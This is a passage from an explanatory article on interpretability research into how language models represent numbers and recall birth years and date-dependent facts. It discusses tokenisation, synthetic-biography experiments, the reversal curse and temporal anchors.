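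A general logarithmic scale would also be little use for dates, because 1929 is only 1.4% larger than 1902. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) estimated the size of numbers in scientific papers from Mistral 7B's vectors with a median error of 19%, which would be about 360 years for 1902. A model that places people in roughly the right decade must have a finer scale for years or combine the rough size with other information.

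The two forms can also coexist as waves of different lengths. A wave that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit, while one that repeats only after thousands changes slowly, like a quantity. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used wave-based probes to read number tokens almost perfectly from the embeddings of several open models, although OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the method to multi-token numbers and the results of arithmetic.

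Models therefore probably hold numbers both as quantities and as separate digits. For birth years, there is direct evidence only for the quantity. The experiments on digits used numbers from the prompt or the results of sums, so they don't show whether the vector at the end of "Karl Popper" contains a separate 1, 9, 0 and 2.

### A later year in two tokens

Sometimes the prompt limits which years make sense. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They used only years that the tokeniser splits into two pairs of digits, such as 17|32. A year like 1700 has its own token, so the model would never have seen "17" followed by "00" in ordinary training text, and its failure to write "00" would not be evidence of how well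 it handles dates.

GPT-2 mostly chose years after the start year, which together received 81.7 percentage points more probability than the start year and earlier years. To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to one ending in 01, so that 1732, for example, became 1701. They fed this version to selected connections in the model and the original to the rest. If a connection matters, the model should then give more probability to years between 1701 and 1732.

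Attention heads in the middle layers copied the start year to the final position. The last four MLP layers were then mostly responsible for favouring later years. When only the connections between these components received the true start year, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

No single neuron can make the comparison, because each neuron always raises and lowers the same years, and only the strength of its effect varies. In one MLP layer, however, the ten most important neurons together approximated the comparison. As with landmarks, the right answer comes from adding up contributions that are not right on their own.

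Hanna and colleagues also found that the start years are arranged in order inside the model, as expected if it compares quantities. But removing the dimensions containing this order hardly changed performance. A more thorough method, which removed from the heads' output everything a linear probe could read about the start year, only reduced performance from 81.7 points to 64.7. The evidence that the model uses an ordered quantity is therefore much weaker here than in the patching experiments on Llama 2. The MLP layers could instead contain something like a table of which years follow which.

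The model also favours later years when the sentence calls for an earlier one. After "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still gave higher probability to numbers above 32, using the same components. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorised pairs and a general ability to compare numbers. GPT-2 small is a very weak model by current standards, so newer ones may well handle such sentences differently.

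### From candidate years to written tokens

A model can hold considerable information about a number before it writes any digits. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama 2 7B continue series of numbers. They trained probes on the model's vectors at the end of each series, before it wrote the first digit of its answer. The probes predicted the answer's order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy, even though the model needs more tokens to write larger numbers.

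The researchers also had the model write 100 random continuations for each series and calculated their mean and median. For series between −1 and 1, the probes predicted both with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the number the model wrote under greedy decoding. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer is harder to predict because it is a by-product of choosing one token at a time. An average of 100 answers also varies more smoothly than a single answer, which may make it easier to predict.

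*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes a test in which the second digit of a number seemed to depend on the first one written. Qwen3-4B, which also writes digits one by one, answered a request for a number from 1 to 40 with 23. When the researchers switched off a single neuron as the model chose the first digit, it wrote 17. If the model had been copying out a finished 23 with a new first digit, one would expect 13. The test covered only two versions of one request, which did not ask for a fact.

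The following illustration shows what this could mean for a birth year. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a model is unsure when someone was born and gives 1918 a probability of 0.35, 1921 and 1923 a probability of 0.22 each, and 1925 a probability of 0.21. Under greedy decoding, its answer depends on how the vocabulary divides the years:

| Tokens for 1918 | The choice that decides the answer | Year written |
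|---|---|---|
| 1918 | "1918" has 0.35, no other year more than 0.22 | 1918 |
| 19, 18 | after "19", "18" has 0.35 and "21" has 0.22 | 1918 |
| 1, 918 | after "1", "918" has 0.35 and "921" has 0.22 | 1918 |
| 191, 8 | "192" has 0.65 and "191" has 0.35 | 1921 or 1923 |
| 1, 9, 1, 8 | after "19", "2" has 0.65 and "1" has 0.35 | 1921 or 1923 |

In the last two rows, the three years in the 1920s share a token, so their probabilities are added together. Once the model has written "192", the last digit is "1" or "3" with a probability of 0.34 each, or "5" with 0.32. Greedy decoding therefore ends on a year with an overall probability of 0.22, even though 1918 has a probability of 0.35.

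The vocabulary can thus change the written answer even when the probabilities the model assigns to each year stay the same. This depends on whether a token boundary groups several candidate years together before the model chooses between them. Splitting a year doesn't always have this effect, as the second and third rows show.

The less probable year can be closer to the true one on average. If the probabilities are accurate, 1918 is right 35% of the time and 1921 only 22%. But 1918 is off by an average of 3.2 years and 1921 by 2.3, because most of the probability lies in the 1920s. A test that accepts only the exact year would therefore favour the vocabulary with whole years, while a test that measures the size of the error could favour the one with single digits.

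The example also helps explain why a greedy answer is hard to predict. If the probability of "192" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the average year barely changes, but the written year changes from the 1920s to the 1910s.

The illustration assumes that models with different vocabularies would give the four years the same probabilities. But they would have learned from different token sequences, and a year with its own token might be more probable for that reason alone. The illustration also assumes that the probability of "192" is exactly the sum of the probabilities of the years that begin with it, as if the model had already assigned a probability to every complete year. A model that computed the decade first and the last digit later might give different numbers. The effect is also specific to greedy decoding. If the program picks each token at random according to its probability, 1918 comes up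 35% of the time with any of the five splits.

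## Full birth dates: why the order of month, day and year matters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that some of their models recalled full birth dates, such as "October 2, 1996", almost perfectly but usually got the year wrong when they had to give it by itself. This is unexpected because the full date includes the year.

In "Karl Popper was born in 19", the year follows the name with no month or day in between. American-style dates put the year last, so a model trained on them has always seen the month and day before it has to predict the year.

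### Biographies of invented people

When a model trained on web text answers a question about a real person's birth year, that exact answer may have been in its training data. To rule this out, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

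Each biography has six sentences, each giving one fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer or the employer's city. The birth dates cover 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possible dates. A program chose the facts at random and independently, except that the employer's city is always where the company has its headquarters. Apart from that link, no fact can be inferred from another, so a correct answer has to come from recall. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of these biographies for a similar reason.

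In the simplest version of the training data, each person has one biography, and its six sentences always come in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li also made 15 richer versions. Some have up to five biographies per person with different wording, some shuffle the sentences, and some repeat the full name in every sentence. The birth date always has the form "October 2, 1996".

The main model was a 12-layer network based on GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li trained it on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Its training data included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them.

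| Question | Biographies used in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One of the six facts (average) | one per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One of the six facts (average) | five per person, reworded and shuffled | over 96.6% |
| Full birth date | five per person, reworded and shuffled | nearly 100% |
| Day of the month alone | five per person, reworded and shuffled | 82.3% |
| Full birth date | not specified | 100% |
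| Birth year alone | not specified | 20% |

The last two rows come from the slides for *Physics of Language Models*, where Allen-Zhu and Li don't specify which version of the biographies they used. The shortfalls for the day and the year may therefore come from different training data. Random guessing would get the day right 3.6% of the time and the year 0.5%, so even the model that scored 20% had learned some connection between names and years.

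Varying the wording and shuffling the sentences greatly improved recall of whole facts, but recall of the day was still about 18 points lower than recall of the full date. Shuffling moves the date as a block, so the year never comes before the month and day.

Allen-Zhu and Li report the same pattern for networks based on Llama and Mistral, for networks about 5.5 times larger, and for up to 5 million invented people. All of these networks are small, with fewer than a billion parameters. The scores for days and years differed somewhat between designs. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the tokenisers, since 1996 is one token for GPT-2 and four for Llama and Mistral. But GPT-2 also splits some of the years in the biographies, such as 2088, so the contrast is less sharp than the 1996 example suggests.

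### What training teaches and what the question needs

When the model learns to predict "1996", the text in front of it contains the name, the month and the day. Training therefore adjusts P(year | name, month, day). The question about the year needs P(year | name), and probability theory connects the two:

$$P(\text{year} \mid \text{name}) = \sum_{\text{month, day}} P(\text{month, day} \mid \text{name}) \; P(\text{year} \mid \text{name, month, day})$$

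Suppose the model considers only two dates possible for Anya, October 2 and March 14. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Month and day | Probability given the name | Probability of 1996 given the name and this date | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| March 14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Sum | | | 0.875 |

A model with these probabilities should give "1996" a probability of 0.875, but a transformer doesn't automatically apply the formula. When prompted for only the year, it computes its answer from an input without a month or day, and nothing in its training on the biographies made that answer match the formula's result. It could give "1996" a probability of 0.2 for this prompt and still give it 0.95 after "October 2".

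Writing the month and day first avoids the problem. Once the model has written "October 2", its input contains the same kind of text that preceded the year in training, and it no longer has to account for March 14.

The model seems to look up the year from the name and "October 2" together, rather than from the name alone. Either lookup would predict the training text equally well. Both need the name, because about 300 of the 100,000 people share each combination of month and day. An MLP layer can respond to a combination, as with "Michael" and "Jordan", and the month and day are always available when the model predicts the year. This is an inference from the model's answers, since the test of partial recall doesn't show which neurons store the year.

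In principle, the model could also work out the month and day internally and use them to find the year, all in one pass. Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiments suggest that their models are bad at using a fact they haven't written out. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to answer whether someone was born in an even month. The order of the date can't be the obstacle here, because the month comes first. With 10,000 people in the fine-tuning data, the model got 75.9% right when it answered directly and 94.2% when it wrote the month before answering. With 50,000 people, direct answers reached 95.3%, so the model can learn to do this, but it needs far more examples than a simple rule with twelve cases should require.

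For a harder rule, they ranked the 100 majors arbitrarily and asked which of two people had the higher-ranked major. Even with 50,000 people in the fine-tuning data, the model's direct answers were right only 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. When it wrote both majors first, it was right 99.6% of the time. Training it to write the majors first hardly improved its direct answers.

### Company first, then city

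The same problem can arise between two separate facts. In one version of the data, each person has five reworded biographies with the full name in every sentence, but the employer always comes before the employer's city. Models trained on it answered nearly perfectly when asked for the employer and then the city, but did far worse when asked for the city first. The slides give 98% and 5% for these two orders, again without specifying the data.

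Here it is more obvious why the model wouldn't store the second fact under the person's name. Once it has read "Meta Platforms", it can predict "Menlo Park" for any employee. It only has to learn the headquarters of 263 companies, which is much easier than learning a city for each of 100,000 people. But when it has to name the city first, it can't use that shortcut because it hasn't written the company yet. Shuffling the sentences fixes this, because the city then often comes before the company in training. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the model answered nearly perfectly in both orders.

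This also helps to explain the 9.7% in the first row of the earlier table. When every biography gives the facts in the same order, a person's birth date, birth city, university and major always come before the employer. The model can learn to predict the employer from all of that text together, but the question supplies only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes support this, since they show that training on varied biographies ties facts more closely to the name. So the model may recall whole facts poorly and the year poorly for the same reason. Shuffling sentences improves recall of whole facts because it changes what comes before each one, but the month and day still come before the year.

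The failure is worst when the question fully reverses the order. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model all six facts about a person and asked for the person's first name. Accuracy was close to zero for every version of the data in which the name came first, even when the model trained on biographies and questions together. It improved only when some facts came before the name in the biographies. Berglund and colleagues independently found the same kind of failure in 2023 and named it the reversal curse.

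### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem. One can split the probability of a whole date into factors in more than one way:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{month, day, year} \mid \text{name}) &= P(\text{month, day} \mid \text{name}) \; P(\text{year} \mid \text{name, month, day}) \\
&= P(\text{year} \mid \text{name}) \; P(\text{month, day} \mid \text{name, year})
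\end{aligned}
$$

Both lines describe the same distribution, so a model that had learned the distribution itself could use either. Next-token prediction trains only the factors that match the order of the text, which are those in the first line if every date has the American form. Training on the second line's factors would help with the year. By the same reasoning, though, a model trained only on dates such as "1996-10-02" should have trouble giving the month and day alone. Allen-Zhu and Li used only one format, so their experiment doesn't test this.

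Across five tasks, Kitouni and colleagues found that neither larger models, training on reversed tokens, nor simply letting the model draw on later as well as earlier text reliably solved the problem. They had more success with training objectives that don't favour any particular order.

*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) gives a more favourable account of reversed text, citing earlier work in which reversing part or all of a sentence helped with the reversal curse but rewording it didn't. The two results are compatible if reversal helps only when it produces the order that the question needs. It doesn't produce that order for the birth year. Written backwards, the sentence about Anya begins "1996, 2 October" and ends with her name. The month and day separate her name from the year in the original, and the year comes before her name in the reversed version, so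 neither teaches the model to go from the name straight to the year, as a sentence like "Anya Forger was born in 1996" would.

Even when a model can see the text on both sides, what it learns depends on which tokens it has to predict. If training hides the year but leaves "October 2" visible, the model can still rely on the month and day. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a similar problem with BERT, an older model that learns by filling in hidden words. It tends to connect "Meta" with "Platforms" rather than the company with the employee, and it has trouble even with ordinary questions about a named person.

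More recent studies mostly support this explanation, though they test reversals rather than parts of dates. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, and that models' failures didn't come from misunderstanding the reversed relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens, not necessarily from left to right. It notes that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid question. Asking for the year avoids this problem, since anyone born on October 2, 1996 was born in 1996.

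A model can answer better without having formed a single, order-free version of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of training with hidden tokens on four reversal tests. Reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the item that the reversed question asks for. Even then, probes and the distances between internal vectors suggested the model stored the two directions separately. If the same is true of dates, a model trained on both "born in 1996" and "born on October 2, 1996" might store the year twice, and correcting one copy could leave the other unchanged.

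### Predicting several tokens at once

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, but don't test, multi-token prediction (Gloeckle et al., 2024) as a remedy for partial recall. This method gives the model extra output heads, which are separate from attention heads. At each position, one output head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on.

In GPT-2's tokenisation of "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", the four tokens after "on" are "October", "2", the comma and "1996". At "on", a model with four output heads therefore has to predict the year before it has seen the month or day. This trains the missing link from the name to the year, and the vector at "on" has to contain some information about 1996. A model trained this way might also be better at answering a question about the year, although it would still have to retrieve that information in response to a differently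 worded prompt.

The number of heads needed depends on the tokeniser. If every digit is a separate token, the last digit of 1996 is at least seven tokens after "on". Four heads would reach only the "1", which gives almost no information about when Anya was born.

It also matters how long the extra heads stay in use. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (2025) describes a schedule that starts with all the heads and gradually removes them, in the hope of ending up with a better ordinary next-token head. With at most $k_{\max}$ heads and $E$ epochs (passes through the training data), the number in use at epoch $e$ is

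$$k(e) = \max\left(1,\; k_{\max} - \left\lfloor \frac{e}{E / k_{\max}} \right\rfloor\right)$$

With four heads and eight epochs, the model uses four heads in the first two epochs, three in the next two, then two, then one. It would be trained to predict "1996" from "on" only in the first quarter of training. The link between the two tokens might survive the rest of training, or later training on the ordinary order might weaken it. The paper's experiments don't show which happens, because they focus on the quality of the main head, the speed of the model and the quality of its text.

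### Real people and web text

The invented biographies show clearly that a model can recall a whole date without being able to recall the year on its own. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens with real people. Web pages use several date formats and often put the year soon after the name, with no month or day in between, as in "Karl Popper (1902–1994)" or "born in 1902". A model has therefore probably had plenty of direct training on the year alone for a famous person. In Llama 2, the approximate birth year is already readable at the end of a well-known name, before the model has written any part of a date.

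*How do language models learn facts?* justifies using small models by arguing that, when trained on such biographies, they store and use knowledge much as large ones do. But even if the storage is similar, the failure with years depends on the training text. Real names, unlike the invented ones, also give some indication of when a person was born.

GPT-4's results show how much the order of facts in the training text matters. Allen-Zhu and Li gave it the names, occupations and birth cities of 4,779 celebrities, and it got 99% of their full birth dates right. When they instead gave it the birth date, city and occupation and asked for the name, it was right 42% of the time. That is still far above the zero accuracy in the synthetic experiments, probably because many web pages put dates before names. People have little reason to write the sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* in reverse order,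 and when given a sentence from the novel, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one only 0.8%.

Repetition may give models another way around the problem. *RECALL* (2025) argues that repeated passages in web text create loops, which let a model get from a later token back to an earlier one while still moving forwards. The invented biographies contain far fewer of these loops than web text does.

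GPT-4 also had trouble comparing birth dates that it could give correctly. When it had to answer directly which of two celebrities was born earlier, it was right for 81.6% of all pairs, 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of training data about these people explains the decline. Another possibility is that GPT-4 used only the approximate period when each person lived, which is enough to order most pairs but not two people born in the same decade. That would also fit its score of 50.7% on whether someone was born in an even month, because the approximate period doesn't help answer that question.

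In a shorter version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed on examples of these comparison, odd-or-even and reversal tasks in October 2024. They add that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 failed on the same examples. These models are well behind the leading systems of 2026, and the examples didn't include asking for the year alone. Newer models that write out their reasoning can also state the full date before they answer, so a test would have to prevent this.

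A fair test would need real people whose full birth dates appear in the training text but whose birth years never appear alone. Researchers could search for such people in the training data of an open model such as OLMo, then compare the model's answers about them with its answers about people whose birth years often appear alone.

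## Dates in the question: reading split dates and choosing the fact for that time

Some questions contain a date, such as "Which team did Omid Namazi play for in 06/10/1990?" A player can belong to several teams over a career, so the model has to read the date, which its tokeniser may have split in odd places, and choose the team he played for at that time.

### Scoring the split of a date

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, tested whether models do worse on dates that their tokenisers split badly. They rewrote existing questions in various date formats, which gave 6,500 test questions of three kinds:

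- 3,000 questions ask for a fact that depends on a date, such as Namazi's team. Each of 500 originals appears in six formats.
- 1,500 questions ask whether two dates are the same, such as 20251403 and March 14th 2025.
- 2,000 questions ask for date arithmetic, such as the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. Since 5/4 can mean April 5 or May 4, both November 18 and December 17, 1997 count as correct.

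To score a tokeniser, they compare its split of a date with an ideal split into day, month and year. They call the result the date fragmentation ratio:

$$F = 0.10\,s + 0.10\,d + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up a day, month or year, and $d$ is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. $N$ is the number of tokens and $N_b$ the number in the ideal split. The last term measures how much the two sets of tokens differ:

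$$\theta = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{t} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{t}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ list how often each token occurs in the actual and the ideal split, so $\theta$ is 0 if the splits match and 1 if they have no token in common.

Bhatia and colleagues give ratios for "10271606", which stands for October 27, 1606. The ideal split is 10|27|1606. Llama 3's tokeniser produces 102|716|06, which has the right number of tokens but shares none of them with the ideal split. For this split, the formula gives 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, which matches the reported ratio, but for most of the others its result differs from the one reported.

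| Tokens for "10271606" | Models | F by the formula | F as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, 716, 06 | Llama 3, GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1027, 16, 06 | GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10, 27, 16, 06 | OLMo | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| eight single digits | Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| eight digits and a token for the space | Llama 2, Phi 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

*Date Fragments* doesn't explain the differences, but its reported values seem to be older than its formula. *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had already scored the same string for "semantic integrity", and each score is exactly one minus the corresponding ratio in *Date Fragments*. *DateLogicQA* gives no formula for its scores. The *Date Fragments* formula would produce all the reported values if the weights of $s$ and $\theta$ were swapped and the penalty for extra tokens began only after the fifth token. This is a guess,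 though, and a formula with that many adjustable numbers could match so few values by coincidence.

The formula and the reported values at least rank the five splits in the same order. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously evaluated the ratio, so it is best used as a rough ranking.

### Does a worse split cause worse answers?

Bhatia and colleagues found a correlation of −0.61 between the ratio and accuracy across six models and four periods. They report that heavy fragmentation is associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 percentage points on historical and future dates, but the source of the 10-point figure is unclear. Compared with dates in 2010–2025, accuracy on dates before 2000 was 3 points lower in Llama 3.2 3B and 24 points lower in OLMo 2 7B. On dates after 2025, it was 5 and 30 points lower, respectively.

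Much of the drop seems to have little to do with tokenisation. Llama 3's average ratio hardly changes between periods: 0.29 before 2000, 0.27 in 2010–2025 and 0.30 after 2025. Yet the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B was 45.3%, 50.5% and 42.8% in those periods. A likelier reason is that the training text contains less about older dates and very little about future ones.

Models with the same tokeniser also differ by more than the claimed effect. The five Qwen2.5 models' average scores over the three tasks ranged from 43.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 64.5% with 14 billion. Qwen2.5 7B also scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B (57.1% against 50.3%), despite having a worse average ratio (0.55 against 0.29).

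The data for OLMo, which has the lowest ratio of any model, may also be mismatched. The ratio comes from a tokeniser that splits "10271606" into pairs of digits, but the accuracy figures are for OLMo 2, which groups digits in threes and would presumably split the string as Llama 3 does. If so, the correlation matches the ratio for one model's tokeniser with the accuracy of a different model.

A more informative test would keep the model fixed and change only how the date is written. Bhatia and colleagues report accuracies for six formats, and every model did better when the date had separators. GPT-4o's reported accuracy, for example, falls from 71.2% with slashes (DD/MM/YYYY) to 61.2% without them. But 16 of the 36 accuracies in this comparison, including all six for Qwen, match figures elsewhere in the paper to two decimal places. Some of the matching figures belong to other models or to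 averages over different tasks, so there is probably a copying error.

*DateLogicQA* provides separate evidence on date formats, based on 12 models' answers to 190 questions, which four people graded. Models did best when the month was a word, with 57% correct for dates such as "1616, April 23" and 54% for "23April1616". They did worst when the date gave the day of the year, as in "113/1616", with 31% to 34% correct. A model may not recognise a date written without separators. When asked for the date 7 years and 9 months after 10271446, Qwen2.5 72B treated the string as an ordinary number and answered 10353406. The correct answer was July 27, 1454.

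Slashes add tokens, but the ideal split includes them too. They lower the fragmentation ratio by stopping the tokeniser from mixing digits of the day, month and year in one token. Commas helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with addition in a similar way. The position of token boundaries may therefore matter more than the number of tokens. But dates with separators are also more familiar from the training text, and neither paper separates the two explanations.

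The two papers disagree about which periods are easiest for models. In *Date Fragments*, models were most accurate on dates from 2010 to 2025, while in *DateLogicQA* they were least accurate on present dates (35%, compared with 44% for historical and 50% for future dates). The mix of questions probably matters, since a date calculation about 2040 needs no knowledge of what happens in 2040.

### How the pieces of a date come together

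A model can partly compensate for an awkward split by joining the pieces, as it does with words. Bhatia and colleagues tested for this in four Qwen2.5 models, which receive each digit as a separate token. They gave the models pairs of dates in two formats, such as 16061027 and 27/10/1606, and trained a linear probe on the vector at the final position to tell whether the two dates were the same. The table gives the first layer where the probe reached 80% accuracy.

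| Model (layers) | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (24) | 12 | never |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (28) | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (36) | 8 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 4 | 17 |

For dates from 2025 to 2599, the layers were the same as in the first column. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models repair split dates earlier. The first column broadly supports this, but the second doesn't. The researchers suggest that the tokeniser splits the "20" of recent years unevenly, which can't be right for a tokeniser that always separates digits. A simpler explanation is that two dates from the same 16 years tend to share more digits than two dates from a span of four centuries, so they are harder to tell apart.

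The probe may have measured matching digits rather than dates. In these two formats, the same date always has the same eight digits, and different dates usually don't. A model that only compared digits would therefore pass the test without identifying which of them stand for the month.

Bhatia and colleagues also tried to find the order in which a model joins the pieces of a date. For Llama 3 and the string "03122025", which is split into 031|220|25, they used the logit lens to find the positions and layers where each piece, and then the answer "yes", scored highly. They also replaced input tokens with unrelated ones and measured how far the probability of each piece fell. They combined these measurements to score every possible order, and the highest-scoring was "25", "220", "031", "yes", all in layers 26 and 27. Tests on 100 dates in six formats mostly did not show the order year, month,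 day, which Bhatia and colleagues take to be the human one.

This method probably doesn't detect joining. In the example, "220" scores highly at the position of "031". The model hasn't received "220" at that point, so the high score can only reflect a prediction of the next token. The scoring rule also favours orders that follow the text from left to right, so it partly builds in the kind of path the method is supposed to discover. Bhatia and colleagues say they have not evaluated the method for this use.

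### A year that selects the fact

After reading a date, a model has to use it to choose the fact that was true at that time. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020 should continue with Juventus. The landmark experiments didn't involve this choice.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how models choose the fact for a given year. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. They call a year that determines the answer a temporal anchor. Every question had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", with a year from 2010 to 2020, and came after five completed examples about other subjects. They kept only facts that changed during those years and for which the model knew at least two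 answers.

They first used attention knockout to find which positions use information from the year, blocking attention to it in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it from the subject lowered the probability of the right answer when done in the early to middle layers, and blocking it from the final position did so from the middle layers onwards. Blocking it from the relation words had little effect. The year therefore influences the answer both through the subject and directly at the final position.

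To test how the year affects the subject's vector, Niwa and colleagues took the vector at the subject's last token in a prompt about one year and put it into the same prompt about another year. In the Ronaldo example, this means moving the vector at the end of his name from the 2020 prompt to the 2010 prompt. The logit of the answer for the first year rose, that for the second year fell, and those for other years changed little. The vector at the end of "Cristiano Ronaldo" therefore already favours the club for the year in its original prompt, so it is more than a general description of the player from which later layers pick a club.

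When a year comes before the name, the model can narrow down the facts while it is still processing the name, so enrichment can be more selective than it was for the Space Needle.

Most of the year's effect on a subject's vector is specific to that person or organisation, rather than a "2020" component shared by every subject. Niwa and colleagues tested this by averaging the difference between two years over other subjects and adding that average to the subject's vector. Changing the year changes the gap between the two answers' logits. At the most informative layer, the subject's real vector for the year restored 24% to 38% of that change, while adding the average restored at most 10%.

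The relation determines which attention heads read the result. Replacing "played for" with another relation, such as "was attending", changed which heads attended from the final position to the subject much more than changing the year did. The researchers then took the 10% of heads that responded most to the relation and removed only what those heads copied from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads chosen at random.

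That result fits Geva and colleagues' idea that the relation acts as a query, and it is broader than the few examples Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. Addition could still help select the answer, because a head that reads from the subject may raise the scores of several answers at once.

At the final position, attention heads bring in information about the year, but this information doesn't favour either club by itself. When Niwa and colleagues added what the heads had read from one year to the run about the other year, this restored 37% to 49% of the difference in the logit gap. The same addition restored at most 1% when they held the outputs of the MLP layers at that position fixed. MLP layers in the upper part of the network therefore turn the year into a preference for the right answer. GPT-2's late MLP layers do something similar with the start year of a war.

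### Two contributions that add up

Niwa and colleagues then controlled which positions could read the year and measured the difference between the right answer's logit and the logit of an answer for another year. The example below uses invented numbers for a question about 2020.

| Positions that can read "2020" | Logit of Juventus minus logit of Real Madrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | – |
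| The subject | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| The final position | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| All | 1.0 | 2.5 |

In this example, the subject adds 1.2 and the final position adds 0.8. Neither gain is enough on its own, but together they add 2.0, which puts Juventus ahead.

The real gains added up almost as closely, with a sum within 5% of the joint gain in three models and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. The two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest depended on other positions reading the year. Weakening the route through the subject didn't make the direct route stronger, so the direct route doesn't seem to be a backup.

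The balance depends on the kind of fact. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political and other offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. For owners of companies and other things it supplied 14% to 34%, though with fewer examples. The individual facts that relied more on the subject were largely the same across models, with pairwise rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82. The reason probably lies in the facts or in how people write about them, but nobody has identified it.

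Both routes appear in Llama 3.1, whose tokeniser splits 2010 into 201|0, and in Qwen2.5, which receives four separate digits. So neither route seems to need a particular split of the year. But the experiments always blocked the whole year at once, so they can't show whether a model joins the digits first or reads them from separate positions.

The order of the words matters more. If the year comes after the name, the subject's tokens can't carry information about the year, and the model has to rely on the final position or other tokens that follow the year. Niwa and colleagues did not test this because English sentences with the year between the name and the answer tend to be unusual, and the wording itself might affect the model. Their results come only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

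Park and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, had earlier identified what they call temporal heads, attention heads that specialise in knowledge tied to a time. Niwa and colleagues see a hint in one of Park's examples that the model merges the time into the subject, but Park's paper doesn't trace how the year selects an answer. The two accounts are compatible, because a head that carries the year to the subject or to the final position would look like a temporal head. Removing it would damage answers that depend on the year, even though the fact for that year need not be stored in the head. On the direct route, what the heads carry has almost no effect until the MLP layers have processed it.

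Niwa and colleagues also tested heads whose attention to the subject changed more with the year than with the relation. Removing what those heads copied from the subject changed the top answer in only 2% to 5% of cases. This result is not evidence against temporal heads, because a head can affect the answer by reading the year itself without changing how much it attends to the subject.

### When the question gives no year

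Many questions depend on the date without mentioning one, such as who won the most recent Nobel Peace Prize. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data ended in 2023, on 18 facts of this kind. Before being trained to follow instructions, the models gave the answer that was current in 2023 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. Afterwards, they gave the 2023 answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time.

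The study measured which year the models treat as current in two other ways. The first uses verb tense: a model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. Across 13 models without instruction training, it was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. The second way is to ask the model directly or have it complete a phrase such as "The year is".

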